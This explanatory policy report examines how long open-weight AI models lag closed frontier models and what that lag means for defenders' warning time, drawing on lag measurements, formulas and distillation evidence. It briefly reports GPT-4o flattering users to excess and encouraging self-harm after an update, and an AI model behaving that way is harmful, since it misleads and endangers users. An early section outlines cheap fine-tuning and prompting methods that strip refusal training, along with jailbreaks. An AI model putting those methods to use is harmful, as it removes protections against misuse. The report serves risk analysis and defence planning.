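# Closed frontier AI models as advance indicators of what open-weight models will soon be able to do

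## Why a finding in a closed model may foretell what open models will do

Closed frontier AI models are the most capable of their day, and their developers keep them on servers they control. So far, models that anyone can download have reached similar scores on many of the same tests some months later. Several researchers therefore conclude that when testers find that a closed model can give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the finding probably also applies to models that anyone will be able to download before long. People who defend computer networks or public health could use the interval to prepare.

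A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or approved partners. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, but such a model is not necessarily open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who call a model open publish the weights but withhold the training data or the code, so outsiders can change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

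The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) puts the lag at six to twelve months, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025. The lag differs from the score gap, which is the difference in measured capability between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day.

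Developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities by giving them tasks that would matter to an attacker, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. Some developers also run uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. A dangerous-capability finding is a test result, or an official judgement based on such results, that a model could give serious help with harm. Testers use prompts, tools or further training to draw out what a model can do, which they call elicitation, and a model looks safer than it is when they do this poorly.

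A developer that makes an alarming finding about its closed model can still sell access to it with safeguards. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts.

### What changes when the weights are public

Most of those safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. A filter is a separate program, and someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but further training undoes it cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the experiments. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even training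 on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, an attacker can prompt the safety-trained model to write the harmful examples instead of collecting them.

Safeguards on closed models can also be removed or bypassed. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) work on both open and closed models. Open release therefore makes attacks on refusals easier and more reliable, but they were already possible.

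A company that serves a closed model can notice a pattern of abuse, trace it to an account and shut the account, but a developer cannot monitor how people use weights they have downloaded. Nor can it recall those weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference in recall with two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside testers found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot reverse that decision. Because copies also cross borders freely, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

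Tse and colleagues argue that few people need the skill to retrain a large model, because a single competent team can remove the safeguards and post the altered version for ordinary users to download. Cost is a greater barrier, since the largest models need a great deal of hardware to run at all. Tse and colleagues accept that the risk at the frontier therefore lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

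A developer can reasonably tolerate a capability behind filters and account checks that would be unacceptable in a downloadable file. The danger threshold for open weights therefore has to be lower, and testers have to measure the most that a skilled user could extract from the weights. Likewise, for anyone using a closed model as a forecast, the informative results are those testers got with the safeguards switched off, because they show what a future open model would offer someone who had removed its safeguards.

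None of this makes open release a mistake in general, because researchers can inspect open weights, small organisations can build on them, and defenders can run them on their own machines without sending sensitive data to a supplier. The unresolved question is what to do about capabilities that would be dangerous if everyone had them.

### Toner's adaptation buffers

An early form of the argument, in Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), starts from the cost of training. They write a model's performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money its developer spends on computing and *f* improves every year as chips and algorithms get better. Each year, a given level of performance therefore takes less money to reach (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier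 to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Because of these two effects, the biggest spenders usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later at a fraction of the cost. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that how well society can protect itself depends on the time between a capability's discovery and its spread.

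In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, named that interval the "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she describes it as a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still put defences in place.

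Toner's argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best model is at the time. Watching the frontier shows how fast AI is advancing, and it is feasible because frontier models need enormous computing clusters that only a few companies have. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack the power grid or make smallpox. The cost of reaching any given level falls quickly. Toner estimates that a task often moves from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip in only a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less uranium every year, and at lower enrichment. Inspectors could start with a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to inspect farms, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Policing a fixed level of AI capability would likewise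 become more intrusive and less effective each year.

She was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that states keep AI capable of mass harm away from terrorists and rogue regimes by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and requiring safeguards on public AI services. It also proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist, on the grounds that published weights are "irreversibly proliferated".

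Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and say that it buys time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. This is close to Toner's own view, although she takes them to mean that such models must never spread. They mostly disagree about where the effort should go. The same dispute returned in 2026 after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models away from bad actors may draw money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems.

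Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying a capability's wide availability through limited, temporary restraint, and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and more clearly, for instance through uplift trials. She values the existing practice of keeping frontier models private because it adds to the delay. Open developers can also delay wide availability. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

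Helen Toner's examples of how to use the time before open models catch up include training infrastructure operators, building new security tools on the best available models, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, assesses possible responses, then carries some of them out and measures whether they worked. In an interview on Cognitive Revolution (*Helen Toner*), she was blunt that carrying out responses is slow. A disaffected teenager can start using a newly released model at once, but thousands of infrastructure operators with very old software cannot. Even if AI favours defenders in the long run, she expects a dangerous transition first.

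Toner also acknowledges where the strategy could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic and political upheaval, the buffers may be too short to use. New techniques might also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. This would undermine the idea of a warning more than fast progress would, because people already have the weights and could use a technique as soon as it became known. The argument is about misuse by people, and Toner does not expect adaptation to help much against AI systems that escape human control, since societies have long experience absorbing dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

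### The argument in six premises

Toner's essay makes a policy argument that assumes a good deal about how AI develops and how news travels. Restated as a claim about forecasting, the argument needs six premises.

1. Closed models reach a dangerous capability first, and open-weight models reach it after a lag that someone can measure.
2. The lag will hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, finds that open-weight releases have narrowed the gap since January 2025. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the best open models to fall further behind in general ability. If he is right, defenders get more time than they planned for. If the gap goes on closing, they get less.
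3. Equal measured capability means comparable danger. Lambert doubts this too. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he argues that a working attack tool also needs software around the model and computers to run it on, and guesses that a model on the scale of Mythos might occupy about a hundred high-end chips at some $10,000 a day. He labels the figure as a rough guess, but the point survives a large error in it.
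4. The finding is visible outside the developer. A company can use a model internally for months before it tells anyone what the model can do.
5. The finding reaches people who can act on it, and early enough. A table of scores in a technical report does not by itself reach the manager of a water plant.
6. Acting on the forecast is worth the cost of being wrong. That cost varies enormously with the action. A hospital that fixes its old software because of a false alarm still has better software, while a government that bans an open release because of one has destroyed something useful. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on such questions, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act later.

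### Four dates and the warning time

Four dates decide whether a warning comes early enough:

- *C*, when the capability exists inside the developer;
- *F*, when the developer or a testing body shares the finding with people who can act on it;
- *O*, when someone releases open weights with the matching capability;
- *D*, when the defences are in place.

The lag is *O* − *C*. The warning time *W* is the part of the lag that defenders can use:

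*W* = *O* − *F* = (*O* − *C*) − (*F* − *C*)

Every week between the discovery and the sharing of the finding therefore comes straight off the lag. The warning suffices if the defences are ready before the weights are out, that is, if *D* ≤ *O*. If *P* = *D* − *F* is the time that preparation takes, the condition becomes *P* ≤ *W*, or

*P* + (*F* − *C*) ≤ *O* − *C*

The delay in sharing and the time needed to prepare must together fit within the lag. Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer correspond to a later *O* and an earlier *F*. A good enough forecast could even put *F* before *C*, making the warning time longer than the lag.

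In an invented example, a closed model can break into a common type of industrial controller by 1 January. Its developer confirms this and tells the operators on 1 March, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears on 1 October. The lag is nine months and the warning time is seven. If the operators need ten months to replace or isolate the controllers, they finish on the following 1 January, and for three months anyone can attack the remaining controllers with a free tool. Had the developer told them on the first day, they would still have finished a month late. To finish in time, they would have to work faster, or the open release would have to come later, or someone would have had to warn them before the capability existed. If the developer put the closed model on sale on 1 April, an observer who counted the lag from that date would get six months, which is neither the true lag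 nor the warning time.

The condition is still too generous in one respect, because an open release is only one of the ways in which an attacker can get hold of a capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, or train a model of its own on a closed model's answers, a method known as distillation. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this into a formal model. Selected defenders get a dual-use model first and the public gets it after a window of length *τ*. The window gives the defenders an exclusive head start only if

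*T*_P < min(*T*_S, *τ*)

where *T*_P is the time the defenders take to deploy their protection and *T*_S is the time a sophisticated adversary takes to find a substitute. Both times are random. If each event has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, at rate *μ* for the defenders and *λ* for the adversary, the probability of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

In the example of the invented controllers, ten months now becomes the average time to deploy, so *μ* is 1.2 a year, and *τ* is seven months. With no adversary looking for a substitute, the formula has the defenders finishing in time in about 50 per cent of cases. With Commey's baseline adversary, who needs a little over a year on average, the figure drops to about 40 per cent. The baseline is an assumption of the model, not an estimate of any real group's abilities. A constant rate also suits a repair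 programme badly, since some repairs cannot be finished in the first week. Still, the exercise shows that a warning gives defenders some probability of finishing in time, rather than being simply long enough or too short, as a comparison of dates suggests.

Commey's model also bears on who should hear a finding first. Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. If adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate than ordinary defenders, restriction leaves those defenders without the capability for longer than the adversaries. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, because open release also arms the many opportunists who would never have found a substitute. But early access for only a few large companies does little for the small operators who are slowest to prepare, and their *D* falls much later than that of the large companies.

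## How the lag is measured, and why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and those for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone range from two months to eight. Much of the spread comes from differences in which tests are used and in the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### Months and points

On a chart of scores against time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the closed and open curves, and the score gap is the vertical distance. One can grow while the other shrinks. Suppose the best closed score on some index starts at 100 points, then rises by one point a month in the first year, two in the second and half a point in the third.

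| End of | Best closed score | Best open score | Score gap | When closed models had the open score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 112 | 104 | 8 points | month 4 | 8 months |
| Year 2 | 136 | 124 | 12 points | month 18 | 6 months |
| Year 3 | 142 | 138 | 4 points | month 28 | 8 months |

During the second year the lag shortens while the gap widens, because closed models are improving faster and each month of lag corresponds to more points. In the third year closed models improve more slowly, and the lag lengthens while the gap narrows.

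The lag sets the maximum warning time. The score gap matters more to a defender who can use closed models and wants to know how much better they are than the open-weight models available to an attacker.

The lags in the table are also backward-looking. At the end of year 2, the best open model matches the closed models of six months earlier, but an open model will not necessarily reach 136 points within the next six months. If open scores rise steadily through year 3, that will take a little over ten months. Nearly all published estimates give the backward-looking figure, because the time an open model takes to catch up cannot be measured until it has done so.

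### Epoch AI's day-by-day method

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, bases its estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers went through these steps:

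1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on that day.
2. Draw a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, with replacement, so that some results appear twice and others drop out. Recalculate every model's ECI from the new set, and repeat this many times. Each new set is a bootstrap sample.
3. Within each sample, compare the open model's score with those of the models that led the field in the past. Using the same sample for both models is called pairing. It means that a draw with, say, unusually many mathematics results affects both of them.
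4. If the open model scores higher than a past leader in at least 5 per cent of the samples, treat it as having plausibly caught up.
5. Find the most recent date on which a leader that the open model had caught up with still held first place, and count the days since then.

The daily lags averaged four months. The score gap, calculated each day by simple subtraction, averaged 8 points (90 per cent interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

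The 5 per cent criterion is generous to open models, because a closed model still counts as matched if it scores higher in 94 samples out of 100. When Epoch AI required the open model's point estimate (its single best-guess score) to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released with open weights on 20 April 2026, shows how much the measured lag can depend on the criterion. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. By point estimates, and with GPT-5 treated as the leader until Gemini 3 Pro arrived, K2.6 was five months behind on its release day. But the uncertainty ranges of K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap for most of their length, so K2.6 may well have scored higher in one sample in twenty. If it also did so against the GPT-5.2 models that followed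 in December, its lag falls to two and a half months, the time since GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead in early February. The criterion also makes it easier to credit a model with a tie when the model has fewer test results, because its score then varies more between samples.

A rough check supports the longer figure. Epoch AI estimates in a separate analysis that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point rise would take about seven months.

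Even the strict rule understates the lag for someone using a finding as a forecast, because it counts from the last day on which the matched model was the best. By then, GPT-5 had been out for three months. A defender who read an alarming test result for GPT-5 in August 2025 would have had more than eight months before Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, had scored only 148.2.

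In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged about three months since January 2023. The more precise figure was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The newer estimate of four months is weak evidence that open models have since slipped, because it lies well inside the older interval and was calculated differently. The older method measured the horizontal distance between the two curves at each score level and averaged over levels, whereas the newer one averages over days. Point gaps in the two estimates are not directly comparable because Epoch recalculates the scale as results come in. OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in the October table but less than three points below it in the May table.

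The three-month average also combines very different lags. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. In mid-2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was statistically tied with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

### Tests that developers have not seen

Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its estimate understates the gap. Closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so the best public models may be less capable than the best that exist. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. Epoch thinks this is probably because open developers work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks.

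At least one error instead makes the gap look larger than it is. The index scores only models with enough public results, and the May table listed DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April, without a score. In October the institute had noted that missing scores for new open models were probably having this effect at the time.

The lag on private and public benchmarks can be compared by measuring it separately for each score level on each test. The lag for 45 per cent on some test, for example, is the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to reach several score levels that DeepSeek's R1 reached on 20 January 2025, so the lag for each was about 4.3 months. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, covering about 110 score levels that both closed and open models had reached,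 found a lag of four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The near doubling on private tests may be partly an artefact. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store any data. A software fault at the host can make a model slightly worse without anyone noticing, which lengthens the measured lag mainly on private tests. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the questions in the ARC-AGI puzzle tests pass through the developers' own servers whenever someone tests a closed model. Either kind of exposure could raise closed models' scores and make the measured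 lag too long. The first model to cross a threshold has also often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because testers usually try more of them.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) dealt with the hosting problem by running the model itself on cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to rule out a faulty set-up. It also committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that suited a conclusion.

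V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, on the science and mathematics tests. It scored 90 per cent against 96 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 97 against 100 on a mock mathematics olympiad. It fell far behind on the two non-public tests, scoring 46 per cent against 79 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 44 against 78 on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. But it was also far behind on a set of hacking exercises that CAISI does not class as held-out, with an estimated 32 per cent against 71, so unfamiliar questions may not fully explain the gap.

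To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. If model *i* has ability *θ*ᵢ and task *j* has difficulty *δ*ⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = *σ*(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)

where *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each of the five subject areas counts equally. On the scale that CAISI reports, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times as high.

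CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared to match Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Outsiders cannot rerun the non-public tests, so they have to take part of CAISI's result on trust. The measured lag also depends on when the clock starts, regardless of how good the model is. Under the strict version of the day-by-day rule, an open model that narrowly beat GPT-5 in late April 2026 would have been about five months behind instead of eight, because GPT-5 kept the lead until November.

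### Charts built on the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that also combines many benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a snapshot of that index from 17 June 2026. Its chart shows the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat all earlier open models, and measures each one's lag behind the first closed model with an equal or higher score. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

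These lags are short partly because the chart measures them only on release days. An open model that is three months behind on the day it appears is five months behind two months later, unless a better open model has replaced it. Averaging the lag over every day includes this increase between releases.

The chart shows a lag of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the smallest on record and close to what DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks implied. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek's own technical paper gave a longer lag, putting V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models.

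The chart also suggests that the lag is shrinking. It was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, and has since narrowed to between two and three and a half months. By the stopwatch count, the lag grew over much the same period. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows how measures can disagree in this way. A straight line fitted to the lags on the Artificial Analysis index reached zero on 3 December 2026. When he did the same with 18 separate benchmarks from the same company, the average lag stayed at just under five months throughout. He found that much of the total improvement had come in coding.

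Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on that day. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier scores it had matched, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, caution against relying on long trend lines on a single index because every benchmark reflects the era in which it was designed. An index made of tasks that are hard for 2026 models is a poor measure of 2023 models, which all score near the bottom in an order that is mostly noise. The June chart omits one early model for this reason.

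Score gaps are hard to compare over time when the index changes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported late in 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. The gap had doubled from 9 points in June to 18, even though Raschka's time lag of 93 days is slightly shorter than GLM-5.2's 3.4 months. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, so this is not a clean match for the second year of the invented example. One of the tests it added measures how often a model makes things up, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on it. Some of the growth in the gap therefore comes from the new tests, and finding out how much would require rescoring the older models.

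Release dates add further uncertainty because a model's weights may be published after it is announced. The Japanese outlet @IT, in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which finds that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day of the announcement but took 96 days for Llama 3.1. A chart that uses announcement dates would end the lag while the weights were still private, and so understate the time defenders had.

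### Models that run on a home computer

Kimi K3, the strongest open model of summer 2026 on many tests, is in practice too large for people to run on their own machines, according to @IT. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at the lag for models that fit on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500.

The first step was to work out how large a model such a card can hold. The card's memory has to fit the weights, a working memory that grows with the length of the text, and some overhead:

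memory needed = weights + working memory + overhead

An RTX 5090 has just under 30 gibibytes of memory. The researchers allowed 6.6 for working memory, enough for a text of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 2 for overhead. Weights compressed to four bits take about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the remaining 21 gibibytes hold a model of roughly 40 billion parameters. The limit for the previous card, the RTX 4090, was about 28 billion.

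They then fitted one straight line through the scores of the best models under the limit and another through the scores of the frontier models, and averaged the time gap between the two lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice test), 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They summarized the lag as 6 to 12 months, within the 5 to 22 months they had earlier estimated for open models of any size. They warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, since a vote between two free-form answers is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions.

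The estimate depends on how people use the model. Reasoning models often write 20,000 tokens before they answer, which raises the working memory to about 15 gibibytes. By the same arithmetic, an RTX 5090 then has room for only about 25 billion parameters. A user who accepts slower answers, though, can keep part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory. The study is also more than a year old. At the time, small models were gaining 125 LM Arena points a year while frontier models gained 80, which would have shortened the lag if it had continued.

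Whether a model can run on a home computer matters for misuse because someone using their own graphics card doesn't need to rent a server. A company renting out a server to run a larger open model has a record of the customer and could notice something odd.

### Which figure to plan with

The day-by-day estimate is that some open model will match a closed one on mostly public tests after four months, or six on the strict rule. This is a sensible lower bound on the lag when planning against well-funded groups, which can rent the hardware and have skilled people work on the model's weak points.

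A real attack, however, is not a benchmark task, so the lag on unseen tests, which is longer, is the better guide to how soon an open model could carry one out as well as today's best closed model. CAISI finds a lag of eight months, and private benchmarks give eight to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records about seven months on a September 2026 test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Lags on cyber tasks are similar or slightly shorter. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports six to seven.

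Planners can use the home-computer figure of 6 to 12 months to estimate when a lone amateur could have the same ability for the price of a graphics card. All the public figures count from a closed model's release, so they leave out any months in which only its developer had it.

Whether defenders can finish in time depends on which lag applies. Suppose the operators of the industrial controllers, whose work takes ten months, learn of a finding on the day the closed model comes out. They finish six months late if the lag is four months, and two months late if it is eight. If they are worried only about attackers with a home computer, and the lag for those attackers is twelve months, they finish two months early. They would do best to start by replacing the controllers that a well-funded group would want to attack, and end with those that would interest only an amateur.

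## Why open models follow, and whether the past lag predicts the next

The lag figures of four and eight months come from open models that have already caught up. To plan with either figure, the operators of the controllers have to assume that the next open model will take about as long. Whether that holds depends on how capabilities spread from closed developers to open ones. The main routes are cheaper training, copied methods, distillation (training on closed models' answers), and further training of weights that are already public.

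### Cheaper training

Pilz and colleagues illustrate how fast the access effect lowers training costs by citing estimates that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, and that the computing needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image classification halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The computing needed may be falling faster for language models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a quarter of a point of GPT-4 on the ECI with about a seventh as many operations, according to Epoch AI's table. At that rate, the computing needed to reach a given ECI score halves roughly every five months.

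The halving time gives a rough prediction of the lag. Suppose the requirement halves every *h* months and a follower can afford only 1/*g* of the leader's training operations. After *t* months the requirement has fallen by a factor of 2^(*t*/*h*), and the follower can afford it once that factor reaches *g*. So

lag ≈ *h* × log₂ *g*

With a five-month halving time, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing is about a year and a half behind, and each doubling of its relative computing budget shortens the lag by five months. A tenfold disadvantage is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the combined total for two Chinese open developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI).

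The formula assumes that the follower's budget stays fixed relative to the leader's, but new funding can change that quickly. Meta trained LLaMA-65B, its best model of February 2023, with an estimated 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Seventeen months later it released Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 70 times as many operations, nearly twice as many as GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to outscore GPT-4 on the index, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, and it did so mainly because Meta spent more, with little help from the access effect.

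Cheaper training also helps the leaders (the performance effect), so followers can keep matching the leaders' earlier capabilities without overtaking them. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest investors have historically raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens their lead. The lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so the richest developer can hardly improve on the others.

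Limited access to chips is the most likely reason the lag would grow. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying it may be widening. Smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and better Chinese chips would shorten the lag. Closed companies may also pull further ahead by using their best models to speed up their research, an advantage that Epoch AI considers small so far but likely to grow.

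### Copied methods and moving staff

Researchers who know that something can be done put more effort into doing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had reasoning models within months.

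Training DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. By the formula, a tenfold difference should mean a lag of a year and a half, but R1 came out four months after o1-preview and outscored it. o1's advance came mostly from a new training method, which DeepSeek could reproduce with less computing than OpenAI used. A lead that comes from scale should last longer.

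Epoch AI doubts that copying can generally make up for a tenfold gap. A developer that learned a rival's recipe on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and public information rarely includes the whole recipe. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment.

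Some researchers have also moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French developer that releases many of its weights, but higher pay mostly draws researchers to closed companies. Even after adjusting for local prices, OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does. If closed companies publish less and hire more of the people who know how to train large models, the lag should grow. Open developers shorten the lag for one another when they publish their methods, as DeepSeek has done, but closed companies can learn from those papers too.

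### How much distillation contributes

Distillation is the most disputed route. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Google has made a similar complaint. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it works.

The amounts of text involved are small by the standards of AI training. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Lambert thinks that much could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the further training that makes a base model useful.

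It is harder to tell how much computing this saves. Some of the best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained Alibaba's already public Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. The size column counts only the parameters active at any one time.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
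| Qwen2.5, distilled | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the computing of ordinary pre-training on GPQA, and a hundredfold or more on MATH. The difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on what the test measures. The small models distilled from R1 kept most of its skill at competition mathematics but lost much of its knowledge of science. A narrow skill, including a dangerous one, therefore probably spreads faster than a broad one.

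Two other comparisons cover a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation could have reduced the tokens needed by sixfold at most. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and in blind comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that depend on recalling facts.

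Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy and makes a weak guess that distillation cuts the computing needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. If it cuts computing threefold, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to a little over threefold, and the lag predicted by the formula falls from a year and a half to about nine months. That is close to recent lags, but it does not prove much about distillation, because copying methods would also shorten the lag and no one has separated the two effects. Cloutier and colleagues treat distillation as one of several reasons why no advance stays secret for long. Lambert argues that distillation cannot fully explain reasoning models, which usually also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Most evidence about what individual companies did comes from competitors with a commercial interest in the matter.

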